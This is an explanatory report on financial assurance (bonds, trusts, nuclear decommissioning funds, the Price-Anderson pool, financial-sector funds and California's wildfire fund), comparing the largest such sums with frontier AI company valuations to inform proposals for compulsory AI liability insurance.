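# The largest financial assurances ever posted, compared with the value of frontier AI companies

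## What is financial assurance, and what does comparing it with a valuation show?

Financial assurance is money or a guarantee that a company arranges in advance so that its future obligations will be met even if it cannot pay. Governments require it where a business may leave behind large costs, such as sealing a landfill, refilling and replanting a mine, or compensating neighbors after an accident. In the United States, a coal company must post a bond for restoring the land before it can get a mining permit, and the owner of a nuclear plant builds up a fund for dismantling the reactor while the reactor still earns money.

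Some of these sums run to billions of dollars, but they are small compared with the valuation of a leading AI company. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP agreed to pay $20 billion into a claims fund, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. In November 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. BP's fund was 1.6 percent of that amount.

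The contrast matters to people who want binding safety promises from frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. A promise binds a company more when breaking it is more expensive, but a court judgment can't cost a company more than it is able to pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, therefore proposes compulsory insurance for these developers, modeled on nuclear power, against events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

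### The instruments

American rules on hazardous waste and coal mining describe most of the standard instruments. The instruments differ in who holds the money, who takes the loss if the company fails, and what the company pays.

| Instrument | Who holds the money | Who bears the loss if the company fails | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust fund | A financial institution acting as trustee | The public, for any shortfall in the fund | The whole sum, plus the trustee's fees |
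| Surety bond | The surety company | The surety, up to the amount of the bond | A yearly premium, and usually collateral |
| Letter of credit | The bank that issues it | The bank, up to the amount of the letter | A yearly fee, and often collateral |
| Insurance pool | The pool, in part; members may owe the rest | The other members, up to the pool's limit | Regular fees, and sometimes a charge after an accident |
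| Parent guarantee | The parent, among its other assets | The parent; the public if both fail | Very little |
| Self-bond | The company itself, among its other assets | The public | Very little |

A trust fund is the simplest form of financial assurance. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities*, the owner of a waste site pays into the fund over a set period, so that it holds enough by the time the site closes. The weakness is that the owner may go bankrupt before finishing the payments, which leaves the fund short.

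With a surety bond, a third party, the surety, promises to pay if the company does not. A payment bond requires the surety to pay money, while a performance bond lets it choose between doing the work and paying for it. A surety bond works more like a guaranteed loan than like insurance. *Reclamation Bonds*, a guide from the federal coal-mining regulator OSMRE, explains that the premium is a percentage of the bond and does not depend on the risk of a claim. The surety may also require the mining company to repay any money the surety pays out, so it studies the company's credit, experience and net worth before issuing the bond. Once issued, the bond stays in force even if the company stops paying premiums or goes bankrupt, which is when the surety is most likely to bear the loss.

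With a letter of credit, a bank guarantees payment instead of a surety. The bank cannot revoke the letter during its term and must pay when the regulator asks. Annual fees run up to 1 percent of the sum, according to the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress. A $1 billion letter would cost up to $10 million a year, plus any collateral the bank requires.

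Ordinary insurance moves the loss to an insurer in return for a premium. That protection can be weak if the insurer is a "captive", a subsidiary set up to insure its parent company, because a crisis at the parent can leave both unable to pay. An insurance pool spreads the loss across an industry. Several coal states run bond pools that restore the sites failed members abandon. Each member puts up a flat amount per acre, which may be less than the cost of restoring the land, and pays a fee for every ton it mines. The American nuclear industry's pool relies heavily on retrospective premiums, which members owe only after a member has an accident.

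A parent guarantee is a written promise from another company, usually the parent company. EPA also accepts one from a sister company, or from a firm with a "substantial business relationship" with the site's owner, if the guarantor passes a financial test.

A self-bond involves no second company. The regulator accepts the company's own promise on the strength of its balance sheet. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) says that, among other things, a coal operator must have an "A" credit rating, a net worth of at least $10 million, or fixed assets in the United States of at least $20 million. Its self-bonds also may not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth, which is what it owns minus what it owes, leaving out things like patents and reputation. EPA lets owners of waste sites do much the same through its financial test, one version of which requires tangible net worth of at least six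 times the estimated costs.

None of these tests uses the share price. Under the six-times rule, a company would need $120 billion of tangible net worth to vouch for a $20 billion obligation by itself.

In 2005, GAO found that the hazardous-waste instruments that cost companies least, the financial test and the corporate guarantee, left the government with the most risk. A company's finances can collapse between annual reviews, and by then no surety will cover it at a price it can afford. Coal companies' self-bonds carry the same risk. Three of the largest American coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, and the regulator advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds. A year later, self-bonds still made up $1.2 billion of the $10.2 billion of coal assurances in force, and GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing them.

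### Posted, promised and paid

It helps to sort these sums by how readily available the money is to the people who may need it. *Posted* money is already held apart from the company, in a trust or by a regulator. *Promised* money is a right to collect later from the company, its parent, the other members of a pool, a surety or a bank. *Paid* money is what a company provided only after the harm.

A surety bond counts as a promise, even though lawyers say that a company "posts" one. The bond is a document, and the money behind it stays in the surety's accounts with its other assets. Only the collateral that the company hands over counts as posted. Promises vary greatly in quality, and one from a licensed surety is worth more than one from a struggling mining company.

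Adding the three together is misleading, partly because it can count the same dollar twice. Under the schedule in Talking Points Memo's *About the Fund* (2010), BP would deposit $3 billion in the third quarter of 2010, $2 billion in the fourth, and then $1.25 billion a quarter until the total reached $20 billion. At the end of 2010, the fund would have received $5 billion, and the other $15 billion would still be a promise secured by BP assets in the United States. Adding BP's June 2010 promise to its later deposits would count the same $20 billion twice, for a total of $40 billion. Because BP arranged all of it after the spill, the whole amount belongs under "paid".

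Paid sums are also a skewed sample, because they are limited by what companies could afford. If a company causes a disaster far beyond its means and goes bankrupt, the record may show only a small payment even though the harm was large.

What the money is for also matters. An American hazardous-waste site must have assurance for the full estimated cost of closing it. The same rules require only $1 million of cover per accident, and $2 million a year, for injuries to outsiders from sudden accidents such as explosions. A large trust fund for a predictable clean-up may do nothing for the victims of a disaster, so its size is not evidence that the industry has prepared for one.

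Money set aside for the right purpose can still fall short, because the amount is based on an advance estimate of the cost. American regulators seized more than 450 coal-mine assurances between July 2007 and June 2016. Excluding bond pools, GAO found that the money covered the required work in about 52 percent of cases and fell short in about 22 percent. In the rest, officials did not yet know whether it would be enough.

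### Two purposes

One purpose of assurance is to pay for harm. EPA presents its rules as a way to make owners, rather than taxpayers, pay for clean-up. The other purpose is to give a company a reason to take care before anything goes wrong, which Shavell (2005) analyzes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Suppose a person with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person can lose only $100,000, so their expected cost is $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of insurance, the premium is $5,000, five times their expected cost without it. But the premium rewards caution only if the insurer can tell how careful the person is. Otherwise, the insurance may make the person more careless.

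An arrangement can serve one of the two purposes, paying victims and encouraging caution, without serving the other. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that AI developers pay the government a fee, scaled to expert estimates of risk, for disasters too large for any insurer, including human extinction. In return, the government would cover the developers' liability, so victims of a disaster short of extinction could still collect. Nobody could collect after extinction, so for that risk the fee would work only as a tax on risk. The paper also proposes using the fees to help pay for safety research. By contrast, a pool that charges careful and careless members the same rate can pay victims while doing little to reward caution.

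### Valuation and the money a company can reach

A valuation is the price of all a company's shares. It comes from the stock market if the company is listed, and from the latest funding round if it is private. If investors pay $1 billion for 1 percent of a private company's shares, the valuation is $100 billion, though the company has received only $1 billion. OpenAI's reported round brought in $11 billion, less than 1 percent of its $1.25 trillion valuation. Some valuations are larger because they also count shares the company has not yet issued, such as those promised to staff as options.

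Cash is money in the bank and securities that the company can sell within days. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, which for an AI developer are mostly data centers and chips. It turns cash into equipment that creditors might later sell, probably at a discount. Compute commitments are contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. Some cannot be cancelled, so in a crisis suppliers would compete with victims for the same money. A company can therefore have an enormous valuation and rising capital spending but very little money to pay a judgment.

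Two legal facts widen the gap between a company's valuation and what it would pay in damages. The first is limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose what they put into the company, but its creditors normally cannot take their other property. This protects parent companies as well as individual investors. A BP subsidiary set up the trust for the oil-spill claims, and the Department of Justice told BP in its *Statement of Associate Attorney General Tom Perrelli on Deepwater Horizon Escrow Fund* that the money still had to be secured in case something happened to that subsidiary. The second fact, which follows from the first, is that a company can be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable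 of causing billions in losses. The utility would lose the same $100 million in any accident that caused more damage than that. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses that others would otherwise bear.

Whether a company is judgment-proof thus depends on the size of the harm as well as the size of the company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Trout, who works for an AI insurance underwriter, thinks that is roughly the most commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could survive it, but most of the startups probably could not. OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion, was unlikely to have the cash and would have needed to raise it from investors right after the disaster. Its valuation has since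 quadrupled, which makes raising $20 billion easier in normal times. It is less clear how much this would help after a catastrophe, which could also lower the share price.

### Two comparisons

A past assurance divided by an AI company's valuation may be called the precedent ratio. It shows how small the largest sums that governments have obtained from other industries would be for a company of this size, which helps show whether the company could afford a similar demand. It does not measure danger. BP's $20 billion equaled 6.7 percent of OpenAI's valuation in March 2025 and 1.6 percent in November 2026. The ratio fell by three quarters because investors valued OpenAI's shares more highly.

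The other comparison measures the bonding gap, which is the loss a company could cause minus the money that is or could be secured to pay for it. Suppose an AI accident did $100 billion of damage and the developer had $1 billion of insurance. The gap would be $99 billion, whatever the company's valuation. If the developer could have sold shares beforehand and put another $30 billion in trust, a regulator could have reduced the gap to $69 billion. A high valuation narrows the gap only by making it easier to raise money for the trust while investors are still willing to buy shares.

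## What is the largest sum ever set aside in advance?

The largest sums companies have set aside for physical clean-up are for dismantling nuclear power plants. In 2024, 51 American utilities held about $100 billion for this purpose, according to Callan (2025), an investment consultancy that surveys the funds. The largest fund with a single owner appears to be that of EDF, the French state-owned power company, which held €44.6 billion (about $53 billion) at the end of June 2026, according to its *Half Year Results Financial Report 2026* (2026). Financial firms have posted more than either, though mainly to protect one another and their customers.

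### How an American trust fills up

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, set its financial requirements for decommissioning in 1988. The term has a narrow meaning here: removing enough radioactivity from a site for the NRC to end the license. Under NRC's *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, an owner must certify that it has provided at least a minimum amount. A formula sets the minimum from the type of reactor and its heat output in megawatts, P. In millions of January 1986 dollars, it is:

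- for a pressurized-water reactor, 75 + 0.0088 × P, or 105 if P is 3,400 or more
- for a boiling-water reactor, 104 + 0.009 × P, or 135 if P is 3,400 or more

Each year the owner multiplies the result by at least 0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B, where L, E and B are the factors by which the costs of labor, energy and burying radioactive waste have risen. Before this adjustment, the amount is $92.6 million for a 2,000-megawatt pressurized-water reactor and $105 million for one in the largest class. By the end of 2024, the adjustment had raised the $105 million to $549 million for each reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees*.

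The minimum is low compared with owners' estimates for their own sites, which Callan found came to more than $65 billion, against $33 billion under the formula. Kock (2026), in *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding*, told the NRC's commissioners that the certified amounts are not the actual cost but still assure "the bulk of the funds". The formula total is only about half of the owners' total, which is less than "bulk" usually means, although owners' estimates may also include work outside the NRC's definition of decommissioning, such as looking after spent fuel.

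An owner may pay the whole sum before the reactor starts, or make regular payments into an external sinking fund so that the money is there when the reactor closes. Either way, the account must be outside the owner's control. A sinking fund is enough by itself only if customers are bound to fill it, either through electricity prices that a regulator sets to cover the company's costs or through a "non-bypassable charge", a fee that customers cannot escape by changing supplier. Other owners who use a sinking fund must add a guarantee for the shortfall. If the guarantee is a surety bond, it must renew automatically. If the surety cancels the bond and the owner finds no replacement within 30 days, the surety must pay the full amount into the trust before the bond expires. Federal owners may instead simply state that they will obtain the money when necessary.

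Most of the growth in the decommissioning funds now comes from investment returns. Callan found that the funds grew by over 23 percent in the two years to 2024, while the S&P 500 index of American shares rose 58 percent. The typical investor-owned utility's fund held 64 percent of its money in shares. Utilities paid in only $163 million in 2024, less than 0.2 percent of the balance. Investment gains raised the funds from 82.5 percent of estimated decommissioning costs in 2022 to almost 100 percent in 2024, the highest level since Callan's studies began in 2007.

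Rising share prices closed the gap, and a fall could reopen it. If share prices fell 30 percent and nothing else changed, a fund with that typical mix would lose about 19 percent of its value. The same loss across all the funds would put them back roughly where they were in 2022. The national average also combines investor-owned utilities, which held 103.7 percent of their estimated costs, with public power utilities, which held 76.4 percent.

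The NRC's tables give a slightly lower national total of $96.3 billion. The balances for the 94 operating reactors added up to $84.6 billion at the end of 2024, and the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Power Reactor Licensees in Decommissioning* lists another $11.7 billion for closed reactors. Callan's total is about 4 percent higher even though it covers fewer closed reactors, perhaps because it includes money for purposes that the NRC leaves out. A little of the $96.3 billion may be promised rather than set aside, since the balances for closed reactors can include surety bonds and parent guarantees.

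### When is a fund large enough?

The owner of an operating reactor reports to the NRC at least every two years, and every year once the reactor is within five years of closing. The report gives the balance, the amount required, the payments still to come and the assumed rates of growth. Three reactors show how differently owners can meet the same rule:

| Reactor | Held at the end of 2024 | Expected at shutdown | Estimated cost or minimum | Years to shutdown |
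|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1 | $878.5 million | $1,060 million | $530 million (formula) | 9 |
| Beaver Valley, Unit 1 | $360 million | $415 million | $921 million (estimate for the site) | 11 |
| Vogtle, Unit 4 | $24 million | $1,052 million | $549 million (formula) | 38 |

The Arkansas reactor's fund already holds 1.7 times its required minimum. The rule lets owners assume that a fund will grow by up to 2 percent a year above inflation, and that growth alone would bring the balance close to the expected $1,060 million.

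The trust for Vogtle 4, a new reactor, holds less than 5 percent of the minimum, and the rest is due over the next 38 years. So even in the best-known example of posted money, most of the money has not been set aside at the start. If an owner shuts a reactor early, the NRC decides case by case how long the owner has to make up any shortfall.

When the Beaver Valley 1 reactor in Pennsylvania shuts down, its decommissioning fund would hold $415 million, or 45 percent of the estimated $921 million cost. The NRC still found no shortfall at any of the 94 operating reactors, because it also counts what a trust will earn after shutdown. An owner has up to 60 years to finish decommissioning and can leave the reactor in safe storage for much of that time. At 2 percent a year above inflation, $415 million would grow to $921 million in about 40 years if the owner spent none of it. The actual calculation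 allows for spending during that time.

Kock writes that an owner must make up a shortfall before its next report is due, through a parent guarantee, new contributions or growth in the trust. The trust for Fermi 1, a closed reactor in Michigan, has $3.1 million for work that will cost $27.5 million, and a $35 million guarantee from DTE Energy covers the difference. Peach Bottom 1, in Pennsylvania, is $80 million short, and its owner can adjust a charge on electricity customers to make that up. A plant can therefore satisfy the regulator before its trust holds all the money.

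### How well does the NRC guard the money?

Owners may spend trust money only on decommissioning, and they must leave enough in the trust to keep the reactor safely in storage. They need an exemption to use the money for spent fuel or site restoration. They can withdraw up to 3 percent early on, and another 20 percent after filing a decommissioning plan.

In 2023 and 2024, NRC inspectors found four breaches of these limits, at the Palisades, Pilgrim, Oyster Creek and Indian Point plants. Holtec, the decommissioning company running all four plants, had spent a total of $266,000 on activities unrelated to decommissioning. The breaches helped prompt *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (2025), an outside review that the accounting firm Crowe carried out for the NRC Office of the Inspector General.

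The $266,000 is tiny compared with the $11.5 billion that Kock reports for closed reactors, but it includes only what inspectors happened to find. Crowe found that the NRC's financial staff check whether a fund is large enough but do not examine in detail how owners spend it. The inspectors who visit the sites have no financial training, and the staff rarely use the spot-checks available to them. NRC staff knew of one owner whose license required it to give notice before withdrawing money, and Crowe found a second.

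Crowe also compared estimated and actual costs in 62 reports from sites in decommissioning between 2020 and 2024. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 49. Owners gave no explanation for 11 of those overruns, seven of which were at least 25 percent. Some overruns only reflect work done earlier than planned, so they do not prove that the total cost will be higher. Crowe judged the NRC's oversight adequate overall.

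A newer problem is that some closed reactors are reopening, partly to supply data centers. After deciding to restart Palisades, its owner kept withdrawing money from the plant's trust. The owner told the NRC that it was reimbursing itself for earlier decommissioning work, and gave details. Crowe found no rule requiring owners in this position to explain such withdrawals, and suggested that the NRC write one.

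### The largest funds with one owner

One company's fund is a fairer comparison for a single AI developer than a national total. The largest American holding appears to be that of Constellation Energy (2026), which reported $20.5 billion in trusts for decommissioning its reactors at the end of June 2026. That was almost 30 times the $697 million in cash it had on hand to pay creditors that day.

EDF's fund is more than twice the size of Constellation's. French regulations require the company to hold "dedicated assets" worth at least as much as certain long-term nuclear obligations. In June 2026 those obligations came to €39.6 billion, so the €44.6 billion of assets covered 112.6 percent of them, and EDF did not have to add anything that year. (The dollar figure of $53 billion uses the exchange rate at which EDF recorded a sale of dollar bonds in April 2026.)

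That percentage leaves out much of the cost of managing spent fuel, which the rule excludes. EDF's total provisions for spent fuel, radioactive waste, decommissioning and the last loads of fuel were €54.9 billion, and the dedicated assets equal 81 percent of that total. The provisions also depend on the discount rate, the interest rate used to convert future costs into today's money. A change of a tenth of a percentage point in that rate changes the provisions by nearly €1 billion.

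Some of the assets are also hard to sell. About €7.4 billion is in stakes in other companies, including half of the company that owns France's electricity grid operator. Listed shares are easier to sell but can fall quickly. The portfolio's "growth assets", which are mostly listed shares, returned 13.1 percent in the first half of 2026, and EDF partly credits AI and semiconductor companies for the market's strength. This is ordinary market risk for a nuclear fund, but a fund meant to cover harm from AI would have a worse problem if it held the same shares, because a disaster could create claims and destroy the fund's value at the same time. The NRC prohibits a similar overlap by barring trustees for reactor owners that are not regulated utilities from investing in the securities of any reactor owner.

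Germany's nuclear operators paid a fixed €24.1 billion to KENFO, a public foundation created in 2017, and the government took over the waste. KENFO reimburses the government for the costs. Universal Asset Owners' *KENFO's 29% Private Markets Target Faces a €2.8 Billion Liquidity Test* (2026) reports that KENFO held about €28 billion in mid-2026, after paying out €823 million during 2025. It will receive no further contributions from the operators or the government.

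KENFO has to last until the end of the century, and its investments lost 12.2 percent in 2022. Universal Asset Owners cites modeling in which delays in finding a waste site raise the average return the fund needs from 3.7 percent a year to between 5.5 and 6.6 percent. The modelers started from a 2015 cost study based on an outdated design, so their figures are scenarios rather than a forecast of a shortfall. If the money runs out, taxpayers will cover the remaining cost, because the operators have already paid their share.

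Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund had assets of about £20.7 billion in March 2025, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025). About £16 billion of that is in the National Loans Fund, a government account. The money is safe if the plants' operator fails, but more than three quarters of it is owed by the government.

The United States has a second large nuclear fund, for the permanent disposal of spent fuel. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives a balance of $51.4 billion in September 2025. Since 1983, the companies that run reactors have paid $21.8 billion into the fund, and interest and other gains have added $37.3 billion. The waste fund and the decommissioning trusts together hold roughly $150 billion for cleaning up after American nuclear power.

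Money removes only one obstacle to a clean-up, and despite the size of the fund, the country still has no permanent repository. The government has spent $7.5 billion on the first one, mostly on the abandoned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It also owes utilities for the cost of storing fuel that it promised to collect. American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* (2024) gives the size of that liability. The Treasury pays those claims from a separate account, so taxpayers bear the cost of the delay while the waste fund grows.

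### Larger sums in finance

Clearing houses hold larger sums than the nuclear funds. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract and guarantees the trade to both. In return, its members post initial margin, which is collateral to cover the likely loss if a member defaults and the clearing house has to close out that member's trades. Worldwide, clearing houses hold hundreds of billions of dollars of margin, well above the total in the American decommissioning trusts.

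Margin is money actually handed over in advance, and it has been enough in a severe crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the London clearing house LCH closed out the bank's $9 trillion portfolio of interest-rate swaps using only about a third of the margin Lehman had posted for it. The $9 trillion was the face value of the contracts, and the possible loss was far smaller.

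Clearing house members can afford such large deposits for several reasons. The margin needs to cover only the price changes the clearing house expects over the few days it takes to close out a position, and the clearing house can recalculate that amount daily. Members get their collateral back when they close their trades. They can often post government bonds and keep the interest, so $1 billion of margin costs them much less than $1 billion. Margin protects the other participants in the market, who chose to trade there, but not bystanders injured by a bank or trading firm.

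Deposit insurance comes closer to protecting outsiders. The American Deposit Insurance Fund held $137 billion at the end of 2024. Banks pay into it, and riskier banks generally pay higher rates. If a bank fails, the fund repays each customer up to $250,000 per type of account. Most depositors cannot judge whether their bank is sound, much as a nuclear plant's neighbors cannot judge whether its reactor is safe. But depositors are customers of the bank, and the fund covers only their deposits.

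The fund also pools money from many banks, so its size does not show what any one bank could provide. At the end of 2009, after the financial crisis, its balance was about $21 billion below zero because the fund had to allow for expected bank failures. The government agency that runs it made banks pay three years of premiums in advance, which was possible because thousands of them had survived.

The European Union's Single Resolution Fund held about €78 billion at the end of 2023, also raised from charges on banks. Authorities can use it to help restructure a failing bank, but the bank's shareholders and creditors normally have to bear losses equal to at least 8 percent of the bank's liabilities before the fund absorbs any. The fund is meant to keep a bank failure from spreading and to spare taxpayers. It does not compensate people for other harm a bank has done.

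All three count as financial assurance, and they show that an industry can set aside $100 billion. Nuclear power holds the record for physical clean-up. Separate insurance covers accidents at the plants.

### Why the nuclear funds grew so large

Every reactor will close one day, so an owner cannot argue that the cost may never arise. Engineers' estimates of the cost for each site are rough, as the gap between the NRC's formula and the owners' figures shows, but they are good enough to set a yearly payment that can be corrected later.

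Owners can make small payments because the money has decades to grow. A dollar that earns 2 percent a year above inflation becomes $2.21 after 40 years, and at 5 percent it becomes $7.04. This growth is why utilities could contribute so little in 2024 while the balance kept rising, and why interest and gains in the Nuclear Waste Fund exceed the fees. Regulators could build up $100 billion over time by making owners start early and leave the money invested.

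The trusts show that a government can get a very large sum set aside over decades. But many plant owners were monopolies whose regulators let them add the cost of decommissioning to electricity bills, so the trusts are weaker evidence that a government could make shareholders give up the same amount, or that a company with competitors could pass the cost on.

A fund for accidents is harder to provide, because it may be needed in full in the first year. Vogtle 4's decommissioning trust can hold $24 million today because no one expects to dismantle the reactor until the 2060s. If the trust had to pay for an accident now, only that $24 million would be available.

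## How much have industries pooled against a rare disaster?

If an American reactor has an accident, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the cost under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Their pool and the insurance that pays out first could provide up to about $16.3 billion for the victims of a single accident, or 1.3 percent of OpenAI's valuation in November 2026. Reactor owners would pay nearly all of this money after the accident instead of saving it in advance.

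### How the Price-Anderson system pays

Private insurance pays first. Every site with a large reactor must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most insurers will sell, no matter how many reactors it has. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22 percent of the cover, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. One group of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the policies. Its members keep about two-thirds of the risk and pass the rest to other insurers worldwide, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*.

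If a nuclear accident causes more than $500 million in damage, the owners of 95 reactors share the excess equally through a retrospective premium of up to $158.026 million per reactor. If a court finds that this may not be enough, they owe up to 5 percent more. Beyond that, Congress has committed to consider further relief but has not set aside any money for it.

The sum works out as follows:

- insurance for the site: $0.50 billion
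- retrospective premiums: 95 × $158.026 million = $15.01 billion
- total without the surcharge: $15.51 billion
- surcharge: 5 percent of $15.01 billion = $0.75 billion
- total with the surcharge: $16.26 billion

Published totals differ partly because some leave out the surcharge and some count 94 reactors instead of 95. The 95 are the 94 operating reactors and San Onofre 1, a closed reactor in California that still belongs to the pool. An earlier Congressional Research Service brief counted only 94. Counting 94 reactors and including the surcharge gives $16.1 billion, the American Nuclear Society's figure. Older totals are lower because the NRC raises the maximum premium for inflation at least every five years.

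The reactor owners' layer consists of promises to pay rather than a fund, although the NRC's backgrounder describes it as a tier of funds that "contains about $15 billion". Owners have promised about 97 percent of the $16.3 billion and posted little or none of it. Insurers have promised the other 3 percent, and they collect premiums for it every year.

### Collecting the money

The NRC's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 10* (2026), limit how fast the pool can collect. An owner pays no more than $24.714 million per reactor for any one accident in a calendar year. At that rate, collecting the full $158.026 million per reactor would run into a seventh year. The pool could raise about $2.35 billion in the first year. With the insurance, victims would have at most $2.85 billion that year, or 18 percent of the total without the surcharge. A federal court must approve a plan for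 dividing the money before payments can pass 15 percent of the total, so that early claimants don't use it up.

The yearly limit protects owners that could not afford to pay faster. In *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress written for the NRC, Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) tested the finances of selected owners and concluded that the most these owners could afford was between $20 million and $50 million a year for each reactor. Above $50 million, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay.

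An accident involving several reactors could raise the bill past that point. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates that releases from three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima in 2011, would raise the industry's limit to $47.8 billion. The yearly limit applies to each accident separately, so if these counted as three accidents, owners could owe $74 million a year for every reactor they have. Some members would be least able to pay when the pool's nominal limit was highest.

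Every year, each owner must show the NRC that it could pay its premium. It can use a surety bond, a letter of credit, a line of credit or government securities in escrow. It can also submit certified accounts showing that it has the cash or could generate it within three months, an option close to a self-bond.

But the NRC has stronger powers over these companies than most regulators have over a self-bonded mine. If an owner does not pay, the NRC can pay the premium for it and take a lien on all its property. If the owner can afford to repay the NRC but doesn't do so within 120 days of a notice, the NRC moves to suspend its license for 30 days and may then terminate it. A reactor earns nothing without a license, so a healthy company has a strong reason to pay. If the company is bankrupt, taxpayers may bear the loss.

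### From government guarantee to industry pool

The government originally provided most of the cover. In the 1950s insurers would sell only $60 million of it, and companies did not want to build reactors that could expose them to much larger claims. In 1957 Congress added a government guarantee of $500 million and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million.

| Year | Private insurance | Maximum premium per reactor | Government guarantee | Total for one accident |
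|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $5 million | None | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $63 million | None | $7.3 billion |
| 2020 | $450 million | $131 million | None | $13.4 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $158 million | None | $16.3 billion |

(The totals from 1988 onward include the surcharge.)

In 1965 Congress began reducing the government's guarantee by a dollar for every extra dollar of private insurance, and in 1975 it created the pool. The pool reached $400 million when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982. Together with $160 million of private insurance, it covered the full $560 million, so the guarantee for large reactors fell to zero.

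The change relieved taxpayers but did not help victims. The limit had stayed at $560 million for 25 years. Arceneaux and colleagues calculate that inflation cut its value by 70 percent, from about $5 billion in 1957 to $1.48 billion in 1982, in 2019 dollars.

Congress finally raised the limit in 1988, setting a maximum premium of $63 million as a compromise between compensating victims and not overburdening the industry. Congress noted that this was less than a third of the insurance premiums a utility would pay over a reactor's 40-year life.

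The Further Consolidated Appropriations Act of March 2024 allows the NRC to bring new reactors into the system until the end of 2065, but the pool may not grow much as a result. Reactors under 100 megawatts do not join it, and the government still guarantees up to $500 million for them. A plant with several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each can count as one reactor if their combined capacity is at most 1,300 megawatts. The pool also loses $158 million for each large reactor that leaves. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that owners plan to restart three closed reactors, which could add $474 million.

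### What happened after Three Mile Island

The most serious test of the system came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurers' representatives arrived the next day and soon opened a local office. The insurers paid about $1.2 million in living expenses to 3,170 people who had left the area, and $92,000 in lost wages to 636 people. In 1981 they settled a group of lawsuits by putting $20 million into a fund for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million into a public health fund.

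By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million of cover available at the time of the accident. About $29 million of the payments went on legal and other expenses.

Victims received money quickly, which counts in the system's favor. But the insurance alone covered every claim, so the industry pool has never had to pay. No one knows how well dozens of owners would keep up seven years of payments for another company's disaster.

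Price-Anderson also does not cover damage to the plant itself. Cleaning up the Three Mile Island reactor took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for claims. The NRC now requires a separate $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site so that the owner can afford to make a damaged reactor safe.

### Is the liability limit a subsidy?

Reactor owners owe nothing beyond the limit. Critics call this an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents and makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the worst accidents from owners' risk studies. The estimated economic costs outside the plant range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, and the highest is $40.5 billion more than the pool and insurance could pay.

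Supporters reply that victims can claim more easily in return. After a severe release, owners must give up most of their legal defenses, so a victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. One federal court hears all the cases, and victims can claim from the reactor's owner without also suing its suppliers. Ordinary American property insurance excludes nuclear accidents, so people near a plant have little other protection. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, adds that the Act has cost taxpayers very little and that the government also helps to insure against floods and bank failures. The NRC's *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021) recommended only modest changes.

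The low cost so far is only weak evidence that there is no subsidy. Taxpayers would pay only after an accident larger than any the country has had, and protection against such an accident has value even if it never happens. If the yearly chance of a $56.8 billion accident across all American reactors were 1 in 10,000, the expected cost above the limit would be about $4 million a year, or $43,000 per reactor, far less than the $1.1 million insurance premium. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected cost would be $427,000 per reactor, and the actual chance is very hard to estimate.

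Power companies and their suppliers have repeatedly told Congress that they would probably not take part in nuclear power without a liability limit, which suggests that the limit is worth a good deal to them. Abolishing it would not guarantee victims another $40 billion, because the company at fault could still lose only what it owned, and the other owners would not have to make up the difference unless Congress also enlarged the pool.

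### California's wildfire pool

California's Wildfire Fund holds far more actual money than the nuclear pool. The state created it in July 2019, after wildfire claims drove the utility PG&E into bankruptcy. It reimburses PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric for large claims when their equipment starts a fire.

The original fund should eventually provide about $21 billion. By June 2026 it had received $14.7 billion, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), the state body that oversees it. The three utilities had contributed $9.6 billion, which they are not allowed to recover from their customers. Most of the rest came from a surcharge on about 11.5 million customers' bills. The surcharge is due to raise $902 million a year until 2036, and the state can borrow against it if the fund needs cash sooner.

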